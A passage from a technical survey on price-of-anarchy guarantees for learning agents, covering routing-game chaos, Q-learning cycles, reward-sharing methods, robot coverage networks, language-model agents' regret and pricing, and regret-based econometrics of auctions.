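| Very high | 7% | 7% |

A little noise therefore gives some protection in this game and does little harm, but the benefit is small. No rule for setting the temperature guarantees a fixed share of the optimum in all games with blind agents. The proof gives each agent a growing number of nearly worthless options. If the temperature stays above some level, the agents spend almost all their time on those options. If it falls towards 0, they all crowd onto the central resource.

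### Equilibria that learners leave

Some of the equilibria that determine the price of anarchy are unlikely outcomes for learning agents. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) examine the standard examples behind the worst-case cost ratio of 5/2 for congestion games with linear costs. At the bad equilibrium in these examples, agents are exactly indifferent between staying and moving. For a broad class of smooth learning rules, a random starting point leads to that equilibrium with probability zero.

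The covering game with two agents behaves in the same way. Let p be the probability that agent 1 picks B, and q the probability that agent 2 picks A. Agent 1's expected reward is 1 on B and 1 − q on A, so B is better whenever q is positive. Agent 2's expected reward is p on A and 0 from idling, so A is better whenever p is positive. If both choices start with some randomness, p and q rise towards 1, which is the optimum, but they may rise slowly. Under replicator dynamics, a standard continuous-time learning rule, the agents need about 100 units of time to get from p = q = 0.01 to 1/2, and about 1,000 units from 0.001. If training stops early, the agents may still be near the bad equilibrium.

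When A is worth 1.1, the bad equilibrium is strict, and agents that start close enough to it settle there. Only about one in 40 randomly chosen starting points leads to this outcome.

Piliouras and colleagues also calculate averages over random starting points. In one of their games, two agents each bear a cost of 1 at the better equilibrium and w at the worse one. The worst-case ratio grows without limit as w increases, but the average cost of learners is at most twice the optimum because few starting points lead to the worse equilibrium. This average ratio still depends on where zero is set on the cost scale. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost would not change the learners' behaviour, but it would reduce the optimal cost from 1 to 0.01, so the ratio could become far larger. Designers face the same problem when they decide what counts as zero welfare.

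This instability does not help the blind agents in the simulation by Grimsman and colleagues. Each agent strictly prefers the central resource whatever the others do, so a learning rule that steadily improves its reward leads it to that resource from almost any starting point. The agents need noise, or information about one another, to do better.

### Fixed learning rates and growing demand

Log-linear learning changes one agent's action at a time. When many agents adjust at once, they can overshoot. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this for a very large number of drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, who choose between two roads. Each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic. The only equilibrium is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

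The drivers use multiplicative weights. After each round, a driver multiplies the probability of each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The learning rate ε stays fixed. If N is the total demand, x is the share of traffic on the first road and b is its share at equilibrium, then the share in the next round is

x/(x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))), with a = N · ln(1/(1 − ε)).

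For small ε, a is approximately the learning rate times the demand. This formula assumes that the two cost coefficients add up to 1.

With identical roads, traffic settles at an even split as long as a is at most 8. For ε = 0.01, that allows a demand of about 796. Beyond this limit, almost every start leads to a cycle in which most drivers use one road in one round and the other road in the next:

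| a | Split between the roads | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 50 : 50, steady | 1 |
| 8.5 | 30 : 70, alternating | 1.16 |
| 11 | 10 : 90, alternating | 1.64 |
| 18.8 | 1 : 99, alternating | 1.96 |

The ratio approaches 2, the worst value any split can produce. But each road still carries exactly half the traffic on average, so an engineer looking only at average flows would think the system was at equilibrium.

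The price-of-anarchy theorem does not apply here because regret does not shrink to zero. In the 10 : 90 cycle, a driver's average cost is 0.41N per round, while staying on either road would have cost 0.25N. The average regret is therefore 0.16N, which equals the average cost's excess over the optimum. The formulas of Chotibut and colleagues imply this equality for any equilibrium split. The bound with a regret term remains correct, but the regret is too large for it to guarantee a cost close to the optimum.

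If the roads differ, the cycles can turn into chaos. With an equilibrium share of 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a ≈ 9.5. As demand grows further, traffic repeats every two rounds, then every four, and eventually follows no regular pattern. Chotibut and colleagues prove that every uneven equilibrium split leads to Li–Yorke chaos at high enough demand. This means that for some uncountable set of starting points, the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

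A learning rate that shrinks over time makes regret vanish, but the standard regret bound is proportional to the largest possible cost, which grows with demand. When demand doubles, drivers need four times as many rounds to reach the same absolute regret under this bound. If demand grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, the dynamics stay chaotic even when the learning rate shrinks at the same pace. Slow learning is also a problem in small systems. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant that uses only each device's own payoffs failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

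The cycles raise the average cost much more when the cost of each road rises steeply with traffic. Piliouras and colleagues prove that if the cost of each of two identical roads is its traffic to the power p, the average cost can approach 2^p times the optimum, even though the equilibrium is still optimal. For p = 4, that is 16 times the optimum. The highest stable learning rate also falls roughly in proportion to 1/N^p, where N is the total demand, so doubling the demand when p = 4 requires reducing the rate to about one-sixteenth.

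They argue that independent drivers cannot be expected to tune their learning this precisely. The designer of a robot team can do so more easily, because one person sets every robot's learning rate and usually knows the team's size. The risk is greater if the team grows or its rewards change in scale while the learning rate stays the same.

### Q-learning on a congested network

Persistent regret can also lower costs. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulate 100 agents on the road network of the Braess paradox, in which an extra link makes everyone's trip slower. Each agent chooses one of three routes, with these travel times:

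- "Up" takes 1 plus the share of agents on up or cross.
- "Down" takes 1 plus the share of agents on down or cross.
- "Cross" takes the shares on up and down plus twice the share on cross.

At the Nash equilibrium all agents use cross, and each trip takes 2. If half used up and half used down, each trip would take 1.5.

The agents use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps an estimate of the travel time on every route. After a trip, it updates the estimate for the route it took, moving it a fraction α of the way towards the actual time. It then chooses the route with the lowest estimate, except in 1 percent of rounds, when it picks at random. Each run lasts 100,000 rounds.

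The agents often went through cycles instead of staying at the equilibrium. Travel times dropped suddenly towards the optimum and then rose slowly as agents returned to cross. Average times were below 2 and were lowest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. With α = 0.01, the cycles were long and included extended periods close to the equilibrium.

Agents can achieve these savings only if some of them have regret. For given traffic, the cross route is faster than the up route by exactly the share of agents on up, and faster than the down route by the share on down. At the optimum, each agent's trip takes 1.5, although it would take only about 1 on cross. If all the agents eliminated their regret, they would end up on cross and lose the savings.

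In the simulations, average travel times rose when agents also updated their estimates for routes they had not taken, and fast enough updates removed the cycles completely. Outdated estimates had been keeping some agents off the cross route.

A designer who controls all the agents can keep the favourable settings, but separate owners would have reason to change theirs. When everyone else used α = 0.6, a single agent did best with a learning rate of about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues found no common learning rate that it would be in an owner's interest to keep, and when owners competed this way, outcomes were hardly better than the Nash equilibrium. A central system can also influence Q-learners without choosing their routes. In simulations for *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), a recommender steered agents towards the optimum by sending signals that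 they treated as part of their state.

### Low regret with plainly bad actions

Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some valid utility games, agents can have quickly vanishing regret and still play strictly dominated actions in every round. An action is strictly dominated if another action earns the agent more whatever the other agents do.

For example, suppose two vehicles with cameras cover two areas worth 1 each, and a vehicle that switches on its camera adds 0.1 wherever it is. The vehicles swap areas every round and never meet, but they always leave their cameras off. Each earns 1 per round under marginal contribution. A vehicle that stayed in one area with its camera on would meet the other half the time and earn only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 on average. So neither vehicle has regret, although switching on its camera would have added 0.1 in every round.

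The welfare guarantee still holds, and in this case the team achieves 2 out of 2.2. The theorem relies on learning rules chosen specifically to produce such behaviour, so it does not suggest that ordinary training would produce it. But it does mean that low measured regret is not evidence that a policy has learned to avoid obvious mistakes.

Swap regret is a stricter test. It measures what an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another whenever it used the first, so it would detect the unused cameras. Low swap regret does not ensure that agents settle. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six agents and two actions each in which swap regret vanishes quickly while play remains chaotic. The chaos requires a perfectly symmetric start. After a tiny disturbance, the simulated agents moved into various repeating cycles.

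### When a welfare bound implies convergence

In some games, a smoothness bound helps to show that learning settles. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) proves that agents using optimistic gradient descent, which predicts the next payoffs, come close to a Nash equilibrium if the bound λ/(1 + μ) is close enough to 1.

The proof starts from the regret version of the smoothness inequality. If the rewards sum to the welfare, then

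Σ_i e_i ≥ λW* − (1 + μ) · (average welfare) ≥ −(1 + μ − λ) · W*,

because average welfare cannot exceed W*. When the bound is close to 1, the last expression is close to zero, so the sum of the regrets cannot be very negative. Under optimistic gradient descent, however, large changes in the strategies push this sum down. The agents therefore cannot keep making large changes forever, and in some round they must hardly move at all. Agents that hardly move under this algorithm have little to gain from switching.

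If the bound is exactly 1, reaching an equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. In some large games, such as large markets where each participant has little influence on prices, the bound only approaches 1. The theorem may then not cover a small fraction of the agents, which could still gain a lot by deviating.

A price of anarchy of 1 does not guarantee that learning agents will approach an equilibrium. Anagnostides and Sandholm give a three-player game in which all equilibria are fully efficient but optimistic gradient descent never comes close to an equilibrium. The algorithm matters too, since ordinary gradient methods can cycle even when the smoothness bound is 1.

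The theorem offers little for covering problems, because the worst-case bounds of 1/2 and 0.632 are far from 1. Anagnostides and Sandholm also analyze clairvoyant gradient descent, in which each agent responds to the strategies the others are about to adopt. Under a further condition, its average welfare exceeds the smoothness bound while regret still vanishes. The agents must approximate one another's next strategies before every round, which would be difficult for a team with unreliable communication.

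## Experiments with neural-network and language-model agents

No simple equations describe how neural networks and language models learn to play a game, so researchers must run the agents and measure the results. A price-of-anarchy guarantee applies to such an experiment only if the agents have low regret and the experiment measures the welfare that the theorem bounds. Most experiments leave at least one of these conditions unchecked.

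### Robots that copy a greedy planner

In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Target Tracking*, Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained aerial robots to keep ground targets in view. At each step, a robot stays in place or flies 20 units forward, backward, left or right, and its camera covers a strip six units wide. Welfare is the number of different targets the team covers, so it has diminishing returns.

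Each robot observes the relative positions of up to ten robots within 20 units and up to 20 targets it could cover. It encodes these as a vector and sends the vector to robots within 10 units. A graph neural network then combines the vectors of neighbouring robots and outputs a probability for each move.

The robots receive no rewards during training. They learn to reproduce the moves of a central greedy algorithm, which builds up the team's plan by repeatedly adding the move that covers the most new targets. The data set contains 120,000 random situations. In tests with four to ten robots, the methods covered these numbers of targets on average:

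| Method | Targets covered | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 49.12 | 1.00 |
| Central greedy algorithm | 47.21 | 0.96 |
| Trained network | 42.67 | 0.87 |
| Greedy algorithm with neighbours only | 42.00 | 0.86 |
| Random moves | 34.23 | 0.70 |

The network achieves 0.87 of the optimum, compared with a guarantee of 1/2, but random moves already achieve 0.70. The network closes 57 percent of the gap between random moves and the optimum, while the greedy algorithm that uses only neighbours closes 52 percent without any training. The network's clearest advantages are that it is fast, needing less than a millisecond even for 100 robots, and that it transfers easily to other team sizes. Networks trained with 20, 30, 40 or 50 robots covered about 89 percent as many targets as the central algorithm in teams of any of these sizes.

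The guarantee of 1/2 applies to the central greedy algorithm but does not extend to a network that copies it. Suppose one robot can cover 30 targets and nine others can cover one each, with no overlap. A network that copies the nine robots' moves correctly but leaves the first robot idle covers only 9 of 39 targets. Zhou and colleagues also do not report regret, so the bounds for imperfect play cannot provide a guarantee for the network either.

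Limited observation probably accounts for some of the network's losses. Two robots 30 units apart that fly towards each other cover some of the same ground, but they are too far apart to sense each other or exchange messages beforehand.

### Learning from the outcome of each move

Zhou and colleagues' network stops learning once it is deployed. In *Bandit Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Coordination in Unpredictable and Partially Observable Environments* (Xu, Lin and Tzoumas, 2023), robots instead learn during the task. They receive bandit feedback, which means that after each step a robot can work out only the effect of the move it made, not what other moves would have achieved.

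Xu and colleagues' algorithm has a proven bound on tracking regret, which compares the team with the best sequence of moves in hindsight. The robot in the earlier example with two alternating areas has tracking regret even though it has no ordinary regret. Because the guarantee comes with the learning rule, we know that a bound applies without measuring regret afterwards. Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of robots tracking several targets.

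Xu and Tzoumas (2023), in *Leveraging Untrustworthy Commands for Multi-Robot Coordination in Unpredictable Environments*, observe that bandit algorithms with guarantees can be overly conservative, while algorithms without them can be highly effective. They therefore combine the earlier algorithm with commands from outside the team and prove that the loss stays bounded even if the commands are arbitrarily bad. A trained network could presumably supply these commands, and the bound would then give the team some protection against the network's mistakes.

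### Agents that adjust their own rewards

Researchers who train agents usually call marginal contribution the difference reward. Early work treated such rewards as fixed before training. For example, Agogino and Tumer (2005, 2008) developed visualizations that help researchers find rewards aligned with the team's objective, as Gemp, McKee and colleagues note in their review of the field in *D3C* (2022).

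D3C lets agents change their rewards while they learn. Each agent starts with its own reward, and welfare is the sum of these original rewards. The method works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each agent divides its loss among all the agents, including itself, using weights that add up to 1. It then tries to reduce the sum of the shares it has received. At first, each agent keeps 99 percent of its own loss. The total loss stays the same because the weights only redistribute it.

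The agents choose the weights with the help of the price of anarchy. Computing it for the whole game is intractable, so D3C considers only the straight line between the agents' current policies and their policies after the next training step. Applying the smoothness inequality along this line gives an upper bound on the local price of anarchy. In cost form, where 1 is the best value, the bound is the largest of the following numbers over all agents i:

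1 + Δt · max(0, g_i + s_i/(m · L_i)).

Δt is the size of the training step, L_i is the agent's mixed loss, and g_i is the relative growth rate of that loss. s_i is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the agent's own policy, so it is large when the agent could still improve a lot by itself. The user chooses m as an upper limit on the smoothness parameter μ.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually cannot calculate these derivatives, so they use trial and error. An agent changes its weights slightly at random and keeps the change for a while. If its loss grows in that time, it shifts its weights in the opposite direction. In this version, a constant replaces the term containing s_i, so little of the smoothness inequality remains.

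Gemp and colleagues tested D3C in several games:

- Four drivers cross a road network in which a new shortcut raises everyone's travel time from 65 to 80 minutes. The equilibrium therefore has a price of anarchy of 65/80, or about 0.81, in the form where 1 is best. Drivers using D3C came close to the optimum on average.
- In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium reaches 0.9 of the optimum by the same measure, and D3C reached the optimum.
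- In Coins, two agents see a whole 5-by-5 grid and earn 1 for each coin they collect, but taking the other agent's type of coin costs that agent 2. Neural-network agents came close to the return of fully cooperative ones, with occasional relapses into taking each other's coins.
- In Cleanup, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. D3C raised both total and individual rewards compared with agents that did not mix rewards. Agents trained to maximize the total split into three that ate and two that only cleaned, while D3C agents took turns.

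None of these results confirms a welfare bound, because the experiments do not report regret. The regret in a welfare bound has to be measured with the rewards the agents are trained on, while welfare is still measured with the original rewards. The drivers near the optimum would have regret if it were measured by their own travel times, since each could still save time by taking the shortcut, but they no longer minimize those times.

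The local bound can also miss a bad outcome, because the formula gives 1 when the agents have stopped changing their policies and none can improve by a small change of its own, even if the team is far from the optimum. The constant in the trial-and-error version can keep the weights moving in this situation, but not necessarily towards a better outcome. Reward sharing addresses only conflicts of interest, so it would not remove the bad equilibrium of the two-agent covering game.

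D3C requires more communication than a reward computed from nearby teammates. Every agent broadcasts its reward at each step, and the others must also know what share of it they receive. This is only a few numbers, far fewer than a policy's parameters, but an agent that misses a broadcast no longer has the correct D3C reward. OpenAI Five, a team of five game-playing agents, used a simpler scheme in which engineers set the mix by hand. During training, they reduced the weight of each agent's own reward from 0.76 to 0.2, an equal split among the five.

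None of these experiments combines an optimized reward rule, a restricted information network and trained policies. The covering game on a grid comes closest, where robots learned with Gairing's rule and observed only their own states, but their rewards depended on the whole team.

### How much regret language models have

A language model can play a game from a written description, without training for that game. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well several models do this. In each round, a model received a record of what every action would have earned in earlier rounds, then gave a probability for each action. The prompt included an instruction to use this history but did not mention regret.

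The models played six standard types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 games with three or four players and random payoffs. In most cases total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret fell. The models often had lower regret than two standard no-regret algorithms.

Average regret can fall and still take a long time to become small. In a single-agent test with random payoffs over 500 rounds, Park and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's total regret after t rounds grew like t^0.85, compared with t^0.60 for one of the standard algorithms. At these rates, the algorithm needs about six times as many rounds to halve its average regret, and GPT-4o needs about 100 times as many. GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage because its prompt gave only each action's total loss so far, not the individual rounds.

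GPT-4 did less well in two harder settings, where statistical tests could not rule out regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In one, the better of two actions alternated from round to round, with noisy payoffs. In the other, after GPT-4 stated its probabilities, the experimenters assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. A no-regret algorithm can handle both settings by keeping its probabilities fairly even and changing them slowly. Teammates can unintentionally create similar conditions, for instance when many drivers leave a crowded road at the same time and crowd the other one.

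Training can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to minimize regret directly, which requires only payoffs, not examples of correct actions. In both of the harder tests, the trained models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. They also proved that this training can produce a known no-regret algorithm in a very simple one-layer transformer.

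*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, the stricter measure that detects consistently bad actions. It also reports that language models without special training still struggle with simple repeated decisions and cites a 2025 follow-up in which training on regret helped models adapt in single-agent tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their exact regret is weak evidence about current ones.

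These experiments test whether agents have low regret, as the welfare bounds assume, but do not test the bounds. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents with low regret mostly defect, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Games with random payoffs may not satisfy a useful smoothness inequality either, so low regret does not guarantee good welfare in them.

### Route choice with different records of the past

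In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds in a routing game, which has a smoothness bound. The first network has two routes, and the cost to each agent of taking a route is 210 plus 10 for every agent on it. At equilibrium, nine agents take each route and each agent's cost is 300.

The second network adds a bridge that lets agents combine the two congested links and avoid both fixed costs of 210. The bridge route costs an agent at least 30 less than the other routes, whatever the other agents do. At equilibrium, all 18 agents take it and each incurs a cost of 360. At the optimum, only two to four agents take it and the average cost is about 298, so the price of anarchy is about 0.83.

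Goodyear and colleagues varied how the agents saw the past. The record was either a full transcript, which included the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a compact list of rounds. It gave either payoffs or regrets, and it showed either everyone's routes or only the agent's own. The average number of agents on the bridge differed widely:

| Information in the record | Full transcript | Compact list |
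|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own routes | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets and everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets and own routes | 17.5 | 17.7 |

In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same network, human subjects averaged 14.8. Two standard learning algorithms averaged about 13.8. In this game, GPT-4o therefore came closer to equilibrium than the human subjects or these algorithms when it received a short record with the right information.

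With compact lists, regret in the bridge network was close to zero, so the premise of the welfare bound held. Goodyear and colleagues measure regret against the best route in each round, which is usually stricter than measuring it against one fixed route. The two measures agree in this network because the bridge is the best route in every round.

In the bridge network, lower regret made the agents worse off. Compact lists generally led to lower payoffs than full transcripts because more agents took the bridge. In the network with two routes, compact lists led to much higher payoffs and to regret that was four to five times lower. In an average round there, only about 15 percent of the agents were on the emptier route with full transcripts, compared with about 40 percent with compact lists. With roughly these shares, the average cost is 340 when three agents take one route and 15 take the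 other, and 304 when the split is seven and 11.

The standard smoothness bound for such games allows an average cost of 2.5 times the optimum, or about 744 in the bridge network. But even the worst joint action, with everyone on one of the two original routes, gives an average cost of only 390. The bound would therefore hold however the agents played, so the experiment cannot show whether low regret made it hold.

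Showing agents less about the others also made them switch routes less often. This fits the theory that an agent needs to know the rewards of its own actions, not what each teammate did. But a shorter record is not always better. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had far more regret with a summary than with the full history. The summary gave only the total loss for each action, which hid how losses had changed over time, whereas the compact lists in the routing game kept every round.

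### Cooperation that requires regret

Agents can also do better than at equilibrium by not making profitable deviations. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied this with Gemini-based agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. In one game, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium and has a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they receive the same shares and each has a net payoff of 0.9.

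Agents prompted to maximize their payoff in the current round moved to the equilibrium. Other agents were prompted to seek the highest total over ten rounds, with an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and advice to match low bids and punish high ones. Over several runs, these agents came close to the highest possible total payoff. Since their prompt contained most of the strategy, this result does not show that they would have found it themselves.

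Yao and colleagues do not measure regret, but it must be substantial when the agents cooperate. When one agent bids 0.1, the other could earn 1.21 instead of 0.90 by raising its bid to about 0.35, so agents without regret could not keep bidding so low.

The second game is Cournot competition, in which each agent chooses a quantity and a larger total lowers the price. In the two-agent version, an agent that produces x earns x · (15 − total quantity). At equilibrium both produce 5 and earn 25. The agents started there. One then produced a little less, the other followed, and by the fifth round each was producing 3.75 and earning 28.1. Either could then have earned another 3.5 in a single round by producing more. In a game with a known end, cooperation weakened in the ninth round, and in the tenth an agent played its best response.

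The paper cites a guarantee of 3/4 for the bidding game, but that guarantee applies to the value users get from the capacity before they pay. In the two-agent example, this value is 2 however the agents divide the capacity, so the equilibrium is fully efficient by that measure. The paper instead measures total net payoff, which is 1 at equilibrium and can approach 2 with very low bids, so the ratio is only about 1/2. Lower bids shift money from the network operator to the agents, so a designer who counts the operator's revenue as part of welfare gains nothing from this cooperation.

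In larger groups, agents that saw only the sum of all actions behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, even though they had all the information that a no-regret algorithm needs. The other agents affect an agent's payoff only through this sum, so the agent could have used it to calculate what each of its own actions would have earned. Language models therefore sometimes need more information in practice than low regret requires in theory.

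### Prices above equilibrium

In pricing games, agents often gain at customers' expense. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) had pairs of sellers with similar products set prices for 8,000 rounds. Each seller's reward was its own profit. Some sellers kept the same competitor throughout, while others changed competitors at random intervals. Some sellers saw their competitor's last price, and others did not.

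In Arslan and colleagues' experiments, each seller included a small language model, but in the main experiment a Q-learning table effectively set the prices. Profit was measured on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium profit and 1 is a monopolist's profit. Keeping the same competitor raised average profit by 0.27 on this scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.35.

The effect did not depend on punishment. When competitors' prices were hidden and no messages were possible, a seller could not react to a price cut, but permanent pairs still averaged 0.53 on the profit scale, compared with 0.23 for sellers with changing competitors. Prices settled at an average of 1.66 for permanent pairs and 1.58 for sellers with changing competitors. The equilibrium price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

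Most of these resting points were not equilibria. A moderate price cut would have immediately raised a seller's profit in 80 percent of the cases tested for permanent pairs and 60 percent for the others. The sellers therefore had regret, so bounds that assume low regret would not apply to their behaviour. Missing information does not fully explain this, because a seller's profit still reflected the hidden price, and trying a lower price could have revealed the gain. Permanent pairs of simple Q-learners still had much higher profits after a million rounds, so more training did not remove the effect.

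One possible explanation is that two sellers who keep meeting learn from the same series of prices. If one tries a high price and both happen to do well, each raises its estimate of how good its own action was. The estimates can then rise together without either seller reacting to the other. Arslan and colleagues tested several predictions of this account, and the results only partly supported it.

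They also tried language models that set prices without special training. When the prompt left out the competitor's price, keeping the same competitor raised profit by 0.38 for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and by 0.55 for one with 14 billion. Two other models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and OLMo-2, showed no such effect and set high prices whether or not the competitor changed.

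Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market with even stronger competition, where sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so equilibrium prices are close to cost. Most standard learning algorithms reached these prices, although those that learned only from their own profits typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds.

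Language-model agents that read a raw record of both sellers' recent prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that read a summary of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds moved towards the equilibrium when they faced each other. The two groups differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the other seller's prices.

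Two sellers with no ordinary regret can keep prices well above cost in this market, because some coarse correlated equilibria have such prices. Low swap regret rules this out by forcing average profits down to about one step of the price scale.

Whether high prices count as a failure depends on whose welfare the designer measures. The equilibrium benefits customers, but if only the sellers' profits count, it is almost the worst possible outcome, and no useful price-of-anarchy guarantee can hold.

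### Bidding to answer prompts

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a market in which a guarantee is more useful. AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and receives a reward that depends on the answer's quality. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of answering, and welfare is the winning agent's value for the prompt.

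A winner that bids its full value makes no profit, so agents have an incentive to bid less. If the agent with the highest value lowers its bid too far, an agent with a lower value wins. At every equilibrium, average welfare is still at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the optimum. If the agents' values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86 percent.

Close competition also improves it. Suppose at least two agents always value a prompt at a fraction α or more of the average highest value. Neither would let the other win cheaply, so the winning bid, and therefore welfare, is at least this fraction of the optimum. The equilibrium also secures 1 − 1/e of whatever welfare is possible above this floor. Together these give

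α + (1 − α) · (1 − 1/e) = 1 − 1/e + α/e.

With α = 1/2, the guarantee is about 82 percent. The condition is strict because only one model may do well on an unusual prompt. If agents reach 90 percent of the average highest value on only nine prompts in ten, two such agents do not improve the guarantee. Four raise it to about 74 percent, and 16 raise it to about 84 percent.

Trivedi and colleagues then simulated auctions using data on how well real language models answer different prompts. Welfare losses were often much smaller than the general worst case allows. But the bidders were simulated strategists, not language models choosing their own bids, so the simulations do not test whether trained agents come close enough to equilibrium.

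The smoothness argument behind the 1 − 1/e bound also applies to bidders that learn, but their total regret is subtracted from the welfare guarantee. If the optimal welfare is 100 and the total regret is 10, the guarantee is about 53 instead of 63. An operator who knew the bidders' values and recorded their bids could measure this regret, but in a real market the values are private.

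## Regret measured in real markets and road networks

A welfare guarantee can rest on the agents' measured regret instead of an assumption that they have reached an equilibrium. For a valid utility game, the bound for learning agents rearranges to

W* ≤ 2 · (average welfare) + Σ_i e_i,

where e_i is agent i's average regret. An operator can usually measure average welfare directly, so the inequality limits how much better the unknown optimum could be. If average welfare is 60 and the regrets add up to 12, the optimum is at most 132. The system therefore achieves at least 60/132, or 45 percent, of it.

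Regret is worth measuring because sensible learning rules can have high regret. The rule called follow the leader always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a sequence of payoffs on which this rule earns nothing, while either of two fixed actions would earn about half the maximum. The paper also proves that every deterministic learning rule can have regret this large.

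Calculating regret requires knowing what each alternative action would have earned against the others' actual play. This is hard in a market, where participants' values are private, and on a road network, where there is no record of the travel time on a route that no one took.

### Advertisers on Bing

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) inferred regret in Bing's auctions for ads beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the system ranks them by their bid times a score. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The records contain the bids, the scores and the click probabilities, but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser.

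For any fixed alternative bid, the researchers can rerun the recorded auctions and find the change in clicks, ΔP, and the change in payments, ΔC. The advertiser would have gained v · ΔP − ΔC by switching. Its regret is therefore at most ε if, for every alternative bid,

v · ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε.

Suppose an advertiser received 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, and a lower one 80 clicks for $70. If the advertiser has no regret, 20 more clicks were not worth another $40, so its value per click, v, is at most $2. The 20 clicks it would have lost by bidding lower were worth at least the $30 it would have saved, so v is at least $1.50. Now suppose the higher bid would have cost only $120. Then v would have to be at most $1 and at least $1.50, which is impossible, so the advertiser must have some regret. The smallest regret that fits the data is $5 a day, at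 a value of $1.25 per click.

Nekipelov and colleagues examined nine accounts from one industry for a week. Bids in these accounts changed up to several times an hour, so the advertisers probably used bidding software. For each ad, the researchers inferred the advertiser's value by finding the one that minimized its shortfall from the best fixed bid, as a share of what that bid would have earned. About 30 percent of the ads in an account had almost no shortfall. For the rest, the shortfall was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 percent. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the inferred values.

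These figures are lower estimates of regret, but a welfare floor requires an upper estimate. If a click in the second example is worth $3, the advertiser's regret is $40 a day, not $5. Nekipelov and colleagues do not calculate a floor. They cite a proof that welfare in this type of auction averages at least 30 percent of the optimum when advertisers have no regret, but most of the ads they studied don't meet that condition. Their method also assumes a click's value stayed the same all week.

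*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied the same idea to 120 bidders in an experiment, testing whole-number values from 1 to 60. For all but one bidder, exactly one of these values minimized regret. The estimates are therefore precise, but they may be wrong because a bidder may not have been minimizing regret.

Work on price collusion offers an upper estimate of regret. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) audit a seller by the highest regret compatible with its data, using a stricter kind of regret than the comparison with one fixed price. Using this approach for the advertiser above requires some limit on the value of a click. If the operator knows this value is between $1 and $2, the highest possible regret is $20 a day. Sellers are harder to audit because nobody can observe what they would have sold at a price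 they never tried. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a pricing algorithm therefore has to collect extra data to show that its regret is low.

### Welfare floors from auction data

*Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2015) does not infer advertisers' values. It still assumes an equilibrium, but it uses the bids that advertisers actually made instead of the worst case over all possible bids.

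Their argument is easiest to follow for a first-price auction of one item. If a bidder's rivals usually bid low, it could win cheaply, so at equilibrium it must already be making a good profit whenever its value is high. If the rivals usually bid high, the auctioneer collects a lot of revenue. Welfare is the sum of profits and revenue, so it cannot be very low in either case. To turn this into a number, calculate the average highest rival bid that each bidder faces, take the largest of these averages, and divide it by the average revenue. With ρ for the result, welfare is at least

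(1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ

of the optimum. In this auction ρ is at most 1, which gives the familiar 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

For example, suppose two bidders bid independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average rival bid is 1/2 and the average winning bid is 2/3, so ρ is 3/4 and the floor is 70 percent. These are equilibrium bids when values are uniform between 0 and 2 and each bidder bids half its value. The bidder with the higher value then always wins, so welfare is actually 100 percent of the optimum.

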